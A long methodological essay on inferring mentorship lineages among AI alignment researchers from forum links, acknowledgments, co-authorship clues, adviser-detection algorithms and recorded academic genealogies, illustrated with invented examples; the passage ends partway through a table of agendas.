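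Suppose H runs weekly discussion threads on a forum that B and M also use. B writes three comments on H's threads and one on a post by M. M writes one comment on H's thread, and H writes one on a post by B. H's score is then

0.05 + 0.85 × (3/4 × B's score + M's score)

The 0.05 is H's one-third share of the random jumps. H receives 3/4 of B's score because three of B's four comments are on H's threads, and all of M's score because M comments only on H's threads. Solving this equation together with those for B and M gives scores of 0.44 for H, 0.42 for B and 0.14 for M. Although M is B's mentor, M's score is less than a third of H's.

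Matt Brooks got a similar result when he ranked EA Forum authors by PageRank, using posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 with a weighted link from each commenter to the author of the post. Toby Tremlett came first. He was content strategist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his job was to make the Forum a good place for discussion. Brooks thought the result made sense because he had described the ranking as a measure of attention. It should not be read as a measure of intellectual influence.

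The network's design adds to the problem because it credits each comment to the post's author, even if the comment answers another commenter. Forty replies in an argument between two readers would all raise the post author's score. PageRank also cannot count a link against someone, as *Reputation systems supporting negative attestation are very tricky* points out, so a comment that refutes a post raises its author's score as much as one that builds on it.

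Controversial posts may therefore help their authors. Alejandro Botas, who worked with Brooks, had a language model grade about a quarter of the posts. Its controversy grades correlated more closely with the number of comments, and its quality grades with karma. This is weak evidence, because Botas had checked the grades mainly against karma, not against human judgements of quality.

Brooks also looked for "twins", pairs of people whose comments had similar embeddings. One person, Vasco Grilo, was in three of the five pairs, which Brooks attributed to his 1,134 comments. A language model labeled one of those three pairs intellectually aligned. The other person in that pair replied that most readers would conclude the two disagreed on far too much to be called aligned. They had argued about the same subjects in detail, so their comments used similar language.

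### Testing for influence

A better test would start with fellows whose mentors are publicly known. For each fellow, the analyst would rank other authors by how often the fellow linked to them in posts written after the fellowship began, then check whether the mentor came first. The result needs a baseline, such as ranking the same authors by how many posts they have written. If the mentor came first for 12 of 40 fellows by links and 10 of 40 by number of posts, the links would add very little.

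This would test whether links can be used to find mentors. To test whether they reflect influence, someone who doesn't know the authors' names could sort a sample of links by purpose, as Wu and colleagues did with citations, but look for borrowed problems and assumptions as well as methods. The analyst could then recalculate the ranking using only the links that show one author borrowing from another.

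*Research PageRank* (Takagi) proposes a related scheme for research claims, with separate links for support and contradiction. On a forum, this would stop criticism from counting as praise. But it could hide some lineages, since a mentee might adopt a mentor's problem because they think the mentor's solution is wrong.

### Matching accounts to people

A forum network links accounts, so to combine it with the author networks in earlier sections, the analyst has to work out which account belongs to which author. Some accounts use real names, and others use recognisable nicknames, such as "evhub" for Evan Hubinger. The second most-linked post in the 2022 spreadsheet, "Simulators", is by an account called "janus", which doesn't match any ordinary author name.

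Posts that announce papers can help identify who owns an account. If an account describes P2 as "our paper", it could belong to B, C or M. If it also describes P1 that way, it must belong to M, the only person who wrote both. The wording matters because people often link to papers they didn't write. Where the evidence is unclear, it is better to leave the account as a separate node than to guess. A wrong match adds false links to a real person, and some people use a pseudonym to keep their posts separate from their real name.

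Some accounts don't belong to individual researchers. Open Philanthropy, a funder, ranked 37th on Brooks's list, and the EA Forum has a bot called SummaryBot that writes comments. An analyst looking for mentors should remove such accounts before calculating scores.

**Missing co-authors.** The 2026 dataset lists only one account per post, and none for 3.3% of posts. If B and M had written F together and published it from B's account, the dataset would omit M. The 2022 spreadsheet has the same weakness, crediting "Causal Scrubbing" to a single account although the title describes the method as Redwood Research's. *New data visualisations of the EA Forum* counted karma only for a post's first author, as its creator explained after a reader questioned the totals. For a small map, the analyst can find the missing names on the posts.

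**Cross-posts.** Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so an analyst who downloads both sites could count F twice and give its link to P2 a weight of 2. This should be easy to correct, since the two sites share a database and the copies should have the same identifier. Posts that appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum are harder to handle because each copy can have its own comments. The forums' software has a data type for cross-posts, and *lesspub-schema 1.0.1*, a library for reading forum data, includes it. The 2026 dataset has no field for cross-posts, so the analyst would have to compare titles, authors and dates, then merge the copies while keeping both sets of comments.

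## What do acknowledgments reveal about informal mentoring?

Mentors give much of their advice in private and aren't always listed as co-authors for it, but authors often thank them in a short note in the paper or post. In the invented record, A and S thank M in P3, a paper that M did not co-write, and B thanks M and D in the post F. The note in P3 suggests that M was still helping A after their joint paper. F is also evidence of help from D, who appeared in the comment network only because we supposed that D had commented in public.

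### From a note of thanks to a network

Petrovich (2022), in *Acknowledgments-based networks for mapping the social structure of research fields*, collected acknowledgments by hand from 2,073 articles in five leading journals of analytic philosophy, because the database Web of Science records them only if they mention outside funding. It is safer to search the whole document for words like "thank" and "grateful" than to look only under the heading "Acknowledgments". In the same article, Petrovich thanks one colleague under that heading without saying what the colleague did, but thanks him in a footnote elsewhere for pointing out a particular passage.

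The next step is to pick out the names. Petrovich used named entity recognition, software that labels the people, organisations and places in a text. It mistook some other things for people and missed some people. Petrovich corrected these errors by hand and merged variants such as "Tim" and "Timothy". *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics* (Rose and Georg, 2021) reduced 18,949 versions of names to 14,787 researchers. One journal editor appeared under four names, including a misspelling.

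The analyst then classifies the reason for each thank-you, such as supervision, comments, funding or computing. Some reasons have nothing to do with research. *Academic Support Network Reflects Doctoral Experience and Productivity* (2022) found 144 kinds of supporter mentioned in at least 50 dissertations, including families, friends and spiritual figures. Rose and Georg left out research assistants and editorial helpers if the note identified them as such, and assumed that anyone thanked without a reason had helped with the ideas. These choices were sensible for a study of advice in general, but someone looking for mentors should put unexplained thanks in a separate class.

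Matching these names to people is harder than matching authors, because a note seldom gives an affiliation. Rose and Georg found a profile in the database Scopus for every author but, judging by their totals, for only about two-thirds of the people who appeared solely in acknowledgments. Many of the others had probably never published in a journal that Scopus covers, and in alignment D would be missing for the same reason.

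Finally, the analyst draws an edge from each author to each person thanked. Suppose P3 thanks M for discussions, while F thanks M for supervising the project and D for comments on a draft. The result depends on which reasons count as signs of mentoring:

| Reasons counted | Links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | A→M, S→M, B→M, B→D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Supervision and discussions | A→M, S→M, B→M | 2/3 | 1/2 |
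| Supervision only | B→M | 1 | 1/4 |

The false link from S to M is hard to remove without also losing the true link from A to M, because A and S wrote the note together and didn't say whom M helped. Rose and Georg divide each thank-you by the number of authors, which would give B→M a weight of 1 but give both S→M and A→M a weight of 1/2.

C does not appear in the acknowledgments. C wrote one paper with M, but co-authors don't thank each other, and P4 has no acknowledgments. An analyst needs both author lists and acknowledgments, since a mentor may be in either.

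### People thanked together

Petrovich also built two networks that resemble co-citation and bibliographic coupling. The co-mention network joins two people if the same document thanks both. The acknowledgment coupling network joins two documents if they thank the same person.

F thanks both M and D, so the co-mention network has an edge between them. This is the first direct link between D and D's mentor in any of the networks so far. The link is partly luck, since B could just as easily have thanked M alongside a friend from outside the programme. Petrovich warns that people often thanked together may have no contact with each other.

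Coupling joins P3 and F because both thank M, although they share no authors or references. This links work by A and B, two of M's fellows who never wrote together. It could help an analyst find a mentor's group when the mentor no longer co-writes its papers.

People who receive many thanks will share notes with many others, so Petrovich adjusted for this using the association strength:

association strength = times thanked together / (times one is thanked × times the other is thanked)

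M is thanked in two documents and D in one, so their score is 1/(2 × 1), or 0.5. The adjustment can favor rarely thanked people too much. Two people each thanked once, in the same note, score 1, the maximum. A mentor with 20 mentions and a research manager with 10, always alongside the mentor, score only 10/200, or 0.05. Petrovich avoided the most extreme cases by including only people with at least ten mentions in the co-mention map. But this left 327 of 5,774 people, and a similar cut-off in alignment would remove most newcomers.

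### What co-authorship missed in philosophy

Co-authorship provides very little information about analytic philosophy, where 70% of the authors in Petrovich's corpus had no co-author. Acknowledgments were much more informative. They appeared in 94% of the articles and named 5,774 people, about four times the number of authors. Among articles that named anyone, the median was seven people and the maximum was 72.

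Petrovich then grouped the same articles by shared references and by shared acknowledgments. The references gave seven main clusters, which matched familiar subjects such as ethics and metaphysics, and the acknowledgments gave 16. The two groupings overlapped only moderately (Cramér's V was 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

The 442 ethics articles, for example, fell mainly into two of the acknowledgment clusters, with 218 in one and 81 in the other. The paper says that the larger cluster contained 70% of the ethics articles, but its table puts the figure at 49%. Ethics articles made up 70% of that cluster. Either way, many philosophers who worked on the same subject relied on different advisers.

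A map of alignment might show a similar split if two mentors had trained separate groups on the same agenda. But the split in ethics could also have other causes, such as authors mostly asking for feedback from people at their own university or in their own country. Petrovich left the role of geography for later research.

*Mapping the Social Structure of Philosophy of Science Through Large-Scale Acknowledgments Analysis* (Petrovich, Fazzini and Gandolfi, 2025) found a similar gap between thanks and co-authorship. The average acknowledgment named 5.3 people, while the average article had 1.3 authors. People thanked together clustered by method as well as topic, with formal and historical approaches forming separate groups. This is encouraging for mapping lineages, since text clusters tend to reflect shared problems more than shared methods.

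But acknowledgments are unusually informative in philosophy. Papers in the Columbia map of AI safety have much longer author lists, which may already include many of the advisers. Acknowledgments should add more to a map of forum posts, which have few authors.

### What co-authorship missed in finance

Rose and Georg studied 6,597 papers that six finance journals published between 1997 and 2011. Of these, 88% thanked at least one researcher, seminar or conference. More than half of the researchers in the dataset (8,235 people) appeared only in acknowledgments, so a co-authorship network would have left them out. Economics or business was the main field of only 41% of these people, compared with 67% of those who only wrote papers.

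Acknowledgments also connected many researchers whom co-authorship did not. In the acknowledgment network for 2009 to 2011, the largest component contained 96% of researchers, compared with 20% in the co-authorship network from the same papers. Part of the difference is automatic, because a commenter thanked in many papers links them just as a prolific co-author does.

A better test is whether the extra links add new information. Rose and Georg tried to predict how much each author would publish over the next three years. Compared with a basic forecast, co-authorship data reduced the typical error by 10%, acknowledgment data by 12.5%, and the two together by 15%. Each author's own recent output also reduced it by 15%, so the networks would be most useful for people with few publications.

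The people thanked usually had more experience than the authors, which fits mentoring. But many of the relationships were mutual. In 62% of the papers where Rose and Georg could check, the authors thanked at least one person who had thanked one of them in another paper. This looks more like colleagues reading each other's drafts than mentoring.

Being thanked often is not good evidence of mentoring. Petrovich and colleagues found that awards, publications in the field's journals and leadership of professional associations were among the best predictors of how often philosophers of science were thanked. Rose and Georg had to remove journals' managing editors from the lists because they were thanked in nearly every paper. Research managers in fellowship programmes could pose a similar problem, since they meet many fellows every week, but deleting them all could also remove some mentors.

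### Are the thanks sincere?

Some authors may thank people to gain an advantage. They may name famous people to impress editors and readers, or name a harsh critic in the hope that the editor won't choose a reviewer who seems to have already advised on the paper.

*Negatively correlated author seniority and the number of acknowledged people* (Berg and Faria, 2008) found that junior authors in five economics journals thanked more people than senior authors did, even after controlling for the number of co-authors and pages, among other things. Berg and Faria took this as a sign that authors use well-known names to signal quality. But junior authors may also thank more people because they get more help, so the finding doesn't separate name-dropping from mentoring.

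Rose and Georg think authors rarely thank someone who gave no comments, because the person could find out and the authors' reputation would suffer. Half of the papers in their data thanked someone no other paper thanked, and such an obscure name would do little to impress an editor. Most authors also listed names alphabetically, although a strategic author would presumably put the most impressive ones first. Several editors told Rose and Georg that they seldom ruled out a reviewer because of an acknowledgment.

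These are good reasons to think most thanks are genuine, but they don't rule out strategic thanks to prominent people. An author can thank an obscure friend and a famous stranger in the same alphabetical list. Prominent people are also the ones an analyst is most likely to mistake for the founders of a lineage.

Petrovich suggests treating acknowledgments as public signals of whom authors want to be associated with, whether or not those people helped. This avoids guessing at motives, but a research lineage depends on who actually supervised whom. The best safeguard is to give more weight to specific thanks. If an author thanks M for suggesting the second experiment, M could easily contradict the claim, and an analyst can compare that experiment with M's own work.

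### Different customs and missing notes

Fields and groups also differ in whom they thank. *Citations and gender diversity in reciprocal acknowledgement networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that biologists thank people for sharing materials and mathematicians thank them for discussions. Teixeira da Silva, Tsigaris and Vuong (2023) also found wide disparities in the acknowledgment guidelines of 45 journals, publishers, preprint servers and similar bodies.

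Even within finance, papers with acknowledgments named an average of 10.7 commenters in the top three journals and 6.2 in the other three. A group that thanks everyone in the office will therefore look better connected than one that thanks only its main advisers. One remedy is to divide each note's weight equally among the people it names, so that B→M and B→D each get 1/2. This stops long lists from dominating the map, but it also gives little weight to a mentor named in a long list.

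Blind review creates another gap. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, so authors leave acknowledgments out of the version they submit. Authors can restore the acknowledgments in the final version, so an analyst should use that one. If a conference rejects a paper and its authors never post it elsewhere, an analyst may find no acknowledgments for it.

Some advisers also ask authors not to name them, so a person missing from the acknowledgments may still have helped. Nobody can count these cases from the papers, because the requests aren't recorded there. Petrovich points out that authors can also thank people without their knowledge, so a name in the acknowledgments doesn't show that the person agrees with the paper.

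### What could an alignment map extract?

No one seems to have published an acknowledgment network of alignment papers or forum posts. The conference tracker described earlier searched acknowledgments for the names of organisations but did not link people. The team behind *What holds AI safety together?* told a reader that it would look for a way to show how many of its authors with several affiliations are mentors or have ties to fellowships. Acknowledgments would be an obvious first place to look for this information.

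Rose and Georg's own note shows how much one passage can offer. Their paper grew out of a chapter of Rose's dissertation at the University of Cape Town, and the note names 16 people:

| Reason given | People | Evidence of mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| Served on the dissertation committee | 3 | Fairly good for Rose, none for Georg |
| Commented as acting editor | 1 | None |
| No specific reason | 10 | Unclear |
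| Research assistance | 1 | The authors may have supervised the assistant |
| Editorial assistance | 1 | None |

With two authors, the note produces 32 edges, and only the three from Rose to the committee members are fairly good evidence of mentoring. Two of those members, Lorenzo Ductor and Marco van der Leij, had co-written a 2014 study that predicted economists' output from co-authorship networks. Rose and Georg repeated its method with acknowledgments. This combination of a relationship from Rose's training and later use of the same method is close to the evidence that a claim of lineage needs, although a committee member may have examined the dissertation without supervising it.

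The rest of the paper shows that Daniel Opolot, one of the ten people thanked without a stated reason, had written another paper with Rose and Georg, so his thank-you may reflect an ordinary collaboration. The note doesn't name Rose's main supervisor. That may have been Georg, who worked at the same university, in which case the note leaves out the most important mentor because he was an author.

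A paper from an alignment fellowship would need the same treatment, with the programme's mentors and research managers in place of the dissertation committee. Fellows with publicly known mentors could again serve as a test. Suppose 50 such fellows each have one paper, and the mentor is a co-author of 35 papers, is thanked in ten and does not appear in the other five. Adding acknowledgments would raise the share of mentors found from 70% to 90%.

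Identifying those ten mentors would take more work. If each of the ten notes names eight people, only ten of the 80 people named are mentors. If the analyst can use the stated reasons for thanks to rule out 60 of the 70 other people, half of the remaining 20 are mentors.

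## How can a mentor be told apart from other co-authors?

The edge between A and M in the invented co-authorship network doesn't show which of them was the mentor. Acknowledgments sometimes identify the mentor, but many papers don't state who supervised whom. Dates, author order and affiliations can also help, and several algorithms combine such clues to predict which co-author was the mentor.

### Clues that give an edge a direction

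Mentors have usually been publishing for longer than the people they supervise, and have written more papers by the time the two first publish together. The corpus has to include those earlier papers for the difference to be visible. In the invented record, S is a senior researcher but has only one paper, so S looks like a newcomer next to A, who has two.

Author order is another clue. In much of science, the student who did most of the work is listed first and the supervisor last. If the analyst treats the last author of each joint paper as the mentor of everyone else on it, the result is M→A, M→B, M→C and S→A. Precision and recall are then both 3/4, compared with a precision of 3/5 for co-authorship alone.

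But this may be a coincidence, because the names on all three papers are also in alphabetical order. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists often list authors alphabetically, and some alignment researchers come from those fields. Two names fall in alphabetical order by chance half the time, but five names do so only once in 120. So someone whose long author lists are all alphabetical is probably following the custom, in which case the order isn't evidence of who supervised whom.

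*Impact-Oriented Contextual Scholar Profiling using Self-Citation Graphs* (2023) counts a joint paper as evidence of supervision only if the advisee is one of the first three authors and the adviser comes later in the list. It gives the advisee's papers a weight of 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether the advisee is first, second or third author. If a fellow is first author of a paper with the mentor and second author of a paper with someone else, the mentor's share of the fellow's work is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

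The timing of joint papers helps too. Mentees tend to write often with their mentor early in their career and less often later, while colleagues can start working together at any stage. A shared affiliation suggests that two people worked in the same place, but doesn't show who mentored whom. A footnote saying that one author did the work as a fellow indicates that this author was the mentee, but if the paper has several senior authors, it may still be unclear which one was the mentor.

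### The 2010 algorithm

*Mining advisor-advisee relationships from research publication networks* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2010) combines some of these clues in an algorithm that later studies have used for comparison. The algorithm needs only each paper's authors and year. It first lists the plausible advisers of each author, then chooses among them for all authors at once.

The algorithm assumes that an adviser started publishing before the advisee, and that people who have begun to advise others are never advised again. For each pair of co-authors, it calculates two measures from the papers published up to a given year:

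Kulczynski measure = ½ × (joint papers / mentor's papers + joint papers / fellow's papers)

imbalance ratio = (mentor's papers − fellow's papers) / papers by either or both

The Kulczynski measure is high when joint papers make up a large share of each person's work. The imbalance ratio is positive if the supposed mentor has more papers and negative if the supposed fellow has more.

Take a mentor with 40 papers and a fellow with 3, of which 2 are joint. The joint papers are 1/20 of the mentor's work and 2/3 of the fellow's, so the Kulczynski measure is 0.36. The two have written 41 different papers between them, so the imbalance ratio is 37/41, or 0.90. Suppose they reached these totals as follows:

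| Papers up to the end of | Mentor | Fellow | Joint | Kulczynski measure | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 2025 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 2026 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The algorithm then removes a candidate adviser if any of these is true:

- the imbalance ratio is negative while the two are writing together
- the Kulczynski measure never rises during that time
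- all their joint papers appeared in a single year
- the candidate's first paper came less than two years before their first joint paper

The mentor in the table passes if their first paper appeared by 2022. The algorithm treats supervision as lasting from the first joint paper until roughly when the Kulczynski measure starts to fall, so here the supervision would cover 2024 and 2025. If both joint papers had appeared in 2024, the algorithm would have removed the mentor.

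Choosing everyone's adviser at once can give a different result from choosing each person's adviser separately. Each remaining candidate has a score based on the two measures, such as their average. Suppose Q has two candidates: T, with a score of 0.6 for 2017 to 2021, and U, with 0.5 for 2015 to 2018. R also has two: Q, with 0.7 from 2020 onwards, and V, with 0.4. Choosing the highest score for each person would make T the adviser of Q and Q the adviser of R. But Q would then start advising R in 2020, while T was still advising Q, which the algorithm does not allow.

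The algorithm chooses the allowed combination whose scores have the highest product. U→Q and Q→R give 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while T→Q and V→R give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so U becomes Q's adviser despite having a lower score than T. A real network has too many combinations to try them all, so the algorithm passes scores between neighbouring authors and produces a ranked list of likely advisers for each person.

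Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 80–90% on computer science papers. On the invented record, the algorithm would find no mentors, because no pair has joint papers from more than one year. The imbalance ratio alone would give no direction for A and M or for C and M, because in each pair both people have two papers, one of them joint, so the ratio is 0. It would correctly point from M to B, but wrongly from C to B and from A to S, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/4.

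### Learning from known pairs

Later systems use pairs whose relationship is already known to learn how much weight to give each clue. For *Shifu*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a public wiki of doctoral family trees to collect 3,423 adviser-advisee pairs in computer science from sixteen universities. They described each pair with nine features: both people's career ages and numbers of papers when they first wrote together, the difference in their ages, how often and for how long they collaborated, how often they were the first two authors, and a measure of how closely they worked together over time.

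Shifu is a stacked autoencoder, a neural network whose layers learn to re-encode their input in a form from which they can reconstruct it. A final step uses the re-encoded features to decide whether the co-author was the adviser. Shifu had a recall of 92.3% and a precision of 94.1%, which was three percentage points higher than the 2010 algorithm's in the same test. But much simpler methods, including logistic regression, also had a precision above 90% with the same input features, so most of Shifu's success came from those features and not from the neural network.

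Shifu also needs a long record, and it used the first eight years of each advisee's publications. Its results were poor with only the first year and became relatively good with six. For someone whose first paper came out in 2025, six years of data won't exist until the end of 2030.

*Shifu2* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) added institutions and how often two people were the first and last authors on the same paper. In computer science, its precision was 91%, recall 96% and accuracy 93%, which implies that about half of the pairs in the test were real advisers and advisees.

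Mentors are much rarer among ordinary co-authors. *S2AMP* (Rohatgi, King and colleagues, 2022) had about 219,000 known mentor pairs and 1.6 million other plausible ones, or roughly seven false candidates for each true one. Shifu2's figures imply that it found 96 of every 100 true pairs and wrongly accepted about 9 of every 100 false ones. With 100 true pairs and 730 false ones, the same error rates would give 96 correct links and about 67 wrong ones, so precision would fall from 91% to 59%.

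S2AMP scores candidate mentors in two stages. A candidate must have started publishing before the mentee, had more papers than the mentee when they began writing together, and co-written at least two papers with them. The first classifier scores each candidate using 48 features. The second adds 20 features from the network of first-stage scores, such as how much mentoring the candidate seems to have given other people. The reasoning is that mentors usually have several mentees, and that someone who already has a likely mentor is less likely to have another.

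The system's AUC was 0.96, and its average precision across all levels of recall was about 0.74, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Adding author order to the numbers of papers and co-authors raised average precision only from 0.68 to 0.70. Adding the network features raised it to 0.74.

The true precision is probably higher. Rohatgi and colleagues checked 100 mentor-mentee pairs that had been counted as errors because they weren't in the known data, and found that 92 were real. Missed mentors matter more for a young field, since the system gave low scores to mentors who had not yet supervised many people.

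### Can language models recognise a mentor's influence?

*Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026) used a language model trained to recognise authors by their writing. The study started with 28,662 people from the Mathematics Genealogy Project and made embeddings for 5,803 of them, using only papers they wrote alone. It then compared the styles of known advisers and students, and of "siblings" who shared an adviser. Siblings who trained at different universities were the best test, because a shared university could not explain why they wrote alike.

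The study tested known pairs and did not try to identify an unknown adviser. Its method would be hard to apply to newcomers in alignment. Everyone in the study had at least two solo papers, but nobody in the invented record does, and C has only one. Forum posts could supply more solo writing, but recent posts would be less reliable because the spread of language models may have changed how people write. The study used only papers from before 2024 for this reason.

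Similarity of subject is easier to measure, but it is a weak clue. *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compared researchers' papers using SPECTER, the model behind the 2022 alignment map, and found that 98.4% of PhD students' papers were more similar to their mentor's than to a random researcher's. But the random researcher could come from any field, and a neuroscientist's papers would be more similar to almost any other neuroscientist's than to a theologian's. To identify a mentor, an analyst would have to distinguish them from the student's other co-authors, who usually work on the same subject.

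### Genealogies recorded by hand

Databases where people have recorded mentors directly can remove some of this guesswork. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, which covers mathematics, statistics and computer science, had 321,553 records on 6 March 2025. Scientists supply much of the information themselves, and *The classical origin of modern mathematics* (2016) warns that details may be wrong or missing. It found a subject classification for only 43% of the scholars it took from the database. New entries can also be delayed, and in January 2025 the backlog was more than two months (Mathematics Genealogy Project, 2025).

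The user-maintained Academic Family Tree covers more kinds of mentoring. By September 2023 it had about 871,000 people and 882,000 connections. Ke and colleagues linked an earlier version to publication records, producing a dataset of 743,176 mentoring relationships. About 85% are between graduate students and their advisers, and 9% involve postdoctoral researchers. The rest involve research assistants, research scientists and collaborators. The Tree has no category for fellowships, so two users could record the same fellowship differently, or not at all.

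The same dataset has 22,399 researchers in computer science, or 2.8% of the total, and six times as many in neuroscience, where the project began. Ke and colleagues caution that its researchers may not be representative of academics in general.

Machine learning researchers are also spread across subject trees. Neurotree, the original neuroscience tree, places Honglak Lee in the computer science tree, Andrew Moore in the robotics tree and Christopher Atkeson in the linguistics tree. A search covers all the trees, but an analyst who downloads only the computer science entries will miss some of these researchers. AI once had a separate genealogy, but *Academic genealogy*, the Association for Computational Linguistics' list of such resources, now links only to an archive of it.

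Thesis records can be more complete for people who stay in universities. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) used ProQuest, a commercial database of theses, to find advisers for 96.6% of the academics in its sample. When a thesis listed several advisers, the study kept only the first.

For a small field, it may be best to combine these sources and then ask people. MIT's *CSAIL Academic Genealogy* traces the academic ancestry of researchers at the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Its creator started with the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which seemed the best curated source, and filled gaps using libraries, websites and emails to lab members. By June 2026, the graph had 1,322 nodes and 1,473 edges. A similar graph for alignment could include fellowship mentors as well as doctoral advisers, as long as it kept the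 two kinds of link separate.

### Where fellowships break the assumptions

These algorithms mostly reflect academic careers, and several of their assumptions fail in alignment.

If a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks leads to a single paper, both the 2010 algorithm and S2AMP will discard the pair of mentor and fellow. The analyst could lower the requirement to one joint paper, but when Rohatgi and colleagues tried this, precision fell significantly. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* is stricter still. It includes only people with at least five papers and a publishing career of at least ten years, which rules out nearly everyone who has entered alignment through a recent fellowship.

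Both the 2010 algorithm and Shifu assign one adviser to each person. Wang, Liu and colleagues justified this by noting that few students in their data had more than one. Even if the algorithm worked perfectly, it would miss one of the two links for a fellow with a primary mentor and an equally involved co-mentor. S2AMP can give high scores to several mentors, but it was trained on data in which having several is less common.

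The mentor may also have a shorter record than the fellow. Suppose a physicist with 30 papers joins a fellowship under a mentor with 8, and they write two papers together. The imbalance ratio is (8 − 30)/36, or −0.61, so the 2010 algorithm would rule out the real mentor. If the analyst counts only alignment papers, the physicist has 2 and the mentor still has 8. The ratio becomes 6/8, or 0.75, which has the correct sign.

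Counting only alignment papers is a sensible correction for people who change fields, but it can make an experienced professor who has just begun to work on alignment look like a newcomer. A 25-year-old co-author with four alignment papers could then look like the professor's mentor. It is safer to calculate the ratio twice, once with all papers and once with only alignment papers, and leave open who mentored whom if the results differ.

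The rule that nobody returns to being advised causes a similar problem. A physicist may have supervised PhD students for years before becoming a fellow, and some people take part in several fellowships, perhaps mentoring others in between. The rule would prevent the algorithm from identifying these people's later mentors. Shifu also had difficulty with advisers who had been publishing for less than five years. Wang, Liu and colleagues considered this a minor problem because there were few such advisers, but there may be many in alignment.

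Even when the named mentor is identified correctly, a co-mentor or an older fellow may have supervised the work from day to day and answered most of the questions. All of these people might be authors, and the dates and order of names wouldn't reliably distinguish them. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their known pairs don't cover this kind of informal help. A statement of each author's contribution or a specific note of thanks could help show who gave it.

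### Testing a method on known fellows

Before trusting an algorithm to identify mentors on alignment papers, an analyst should test it on fellows whose mentors appear on public programme lists. The analyst must not use these pairs of fellows and mentors to train the algorithm or choose its settings.

To test whether an algorithm can recognise an unfamiliar mentor, the analyst should keep all of each mentor's fellows together in either the training set or the test set. If the sets merely contain different fellows, an algorithm trained on 40 of Neel Nanda's 60 or so MATS fellows could do well on the rest simply by learning that Nanda is usually the mentor. Training on earlier cohorts and testing on later ones would test instead how well the algorithm would work on next year's fellows.

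Suppose the test set has 20 fellows with 26 mentor links, since some fellows have two mentors. The analyst compares the algorithm with a simple rule that picks the last author of each fellow's first joint paper:

| Method | Links proposed | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 18 | 12 | 12/18 = 67% | 12/26 = 46% |
| Last author | 16 | 11 | 11/16 = 69% | 11/26 = 42% |

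The algorithm finds one more mentor than the simple rule but is slightly less precise, so its extra complexity brings little benefit. The sample is also small. With 12 correct links out of 18, a 95% confidence interval for precision is about 44% to 84%.

Recall should be calculated over all mentors, including those who never wrote a paper with their fellow. If only 15 of the 26 links have a joint paper, the algorithm found 12 of those 15, or 80%, which is useful for judging the algorithm itself. But the map contains only 12 of the programme's 26 mentoring links, or 46%.

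The analyst should also look up the six wrong links by hand, as Rohatgi and colleagues did with their false positives. Four might turn out to point to the fellows' PhD supervisors. Supervisors are mentors, so if the map is meant to include every kind of mentor, precision rises to 16/18, or 89%. But the list of true links then has to include all the fellows' PhD supervisors, not just the four the algorithm found. If 14 fellows have a PhD supervisor, and none of these supervisors is already on the list, there are 40 true links and recall falls to 16/40, or 40%.

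## Which groups of mentors and mentees can be seen, and what do they prove?

Nobody seems to have published a map of groups of mentors and mentees across alignment research. Existing maps cover other things. For example, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a spring 2026 project for MATS that tried to find every organisation in AI safety and recorded or estimated each one's headcount and annual spending.

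The closest published evidence links organisations to research directions or lists researchers under agendas. Anyone who wants to know who trained whom has to trace the lineage by hand.

### A genealogy of organisations

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 traces organisations rather than people. It is based on 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a publication or a grant. The compiler gave each event a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and a confidence rating. The main diagram links periods to about 115 organisations, and those organisations to 17 research directions. Wider ribbons represent more events.

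The diagram shows the field moving from theory to experiments. Strategy and conceptual foundations made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety work grew to about 60%. The early figure is fragile because it represents six of only nine events. Anthropic has the most links in the latest period, with 9 of the period's 82 events (not counting grants). The table also lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, many with five people or fewer. The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was researched, and that recent years got more attention.

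A lineage can continue after an organisation closes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed in April 2024, but people who had trained there were already mentoring others elsewhere. A research direction can also continue under a new name. Reward modelling, which trains a system on human judgements, has no event after 2017 because it became a standard part of machine learning. A search for its later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and related terms found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

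The coding also hides which research areas fellowships support. Interpretability has only about $1 million in itemised grants, and it has produced 37 times as many papers as the field's average would predict for that sum. But the genealogy counts fellowships as "field-building", which has $326 million. A grant for interpretability mentors and their fellows would probably fall in that category, so some of the gap may come from how grants are classified.

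### Names under agendas

In the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025, Arb Research sorted about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into some 70 agendas and listed "some names" under many of them. The editors searched for phrases such as "AI safety", went through forum posts, and collected all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. This last step favours established mentors' groups, because a newcomer's paper automatically becomes a candidate for inclusion if one of the 120 co-wrote it.

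According to the review's *Methodology* page, people in an agenda may share methods or aims, or the agenda may depend on "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The editors call the agendas in the 2025 edition "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than those in the previous one.

That choice affects which lineages a reader can see. Agendas built around a leader keep that leader's mentees together, whatever they work on, while agendas built around a type of solution separate the mentees and group each with strangers who take the same approach.

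Owain Evans, who runs a non-profit in Berkeley called Truthful AI, is a good example. Eight people from his public list of mentees appear under at least five agendas:

| Agenda | People named | Evans named? | Evans's mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 13 | yes | James Chua, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni |
| Emergent misalignment | 9 | yes | Jan Betley, James Chua, Alex Cloud |
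| Prompting mild misbehaviour during training | 7 | no | Daniel Tan, Alex Cloud |
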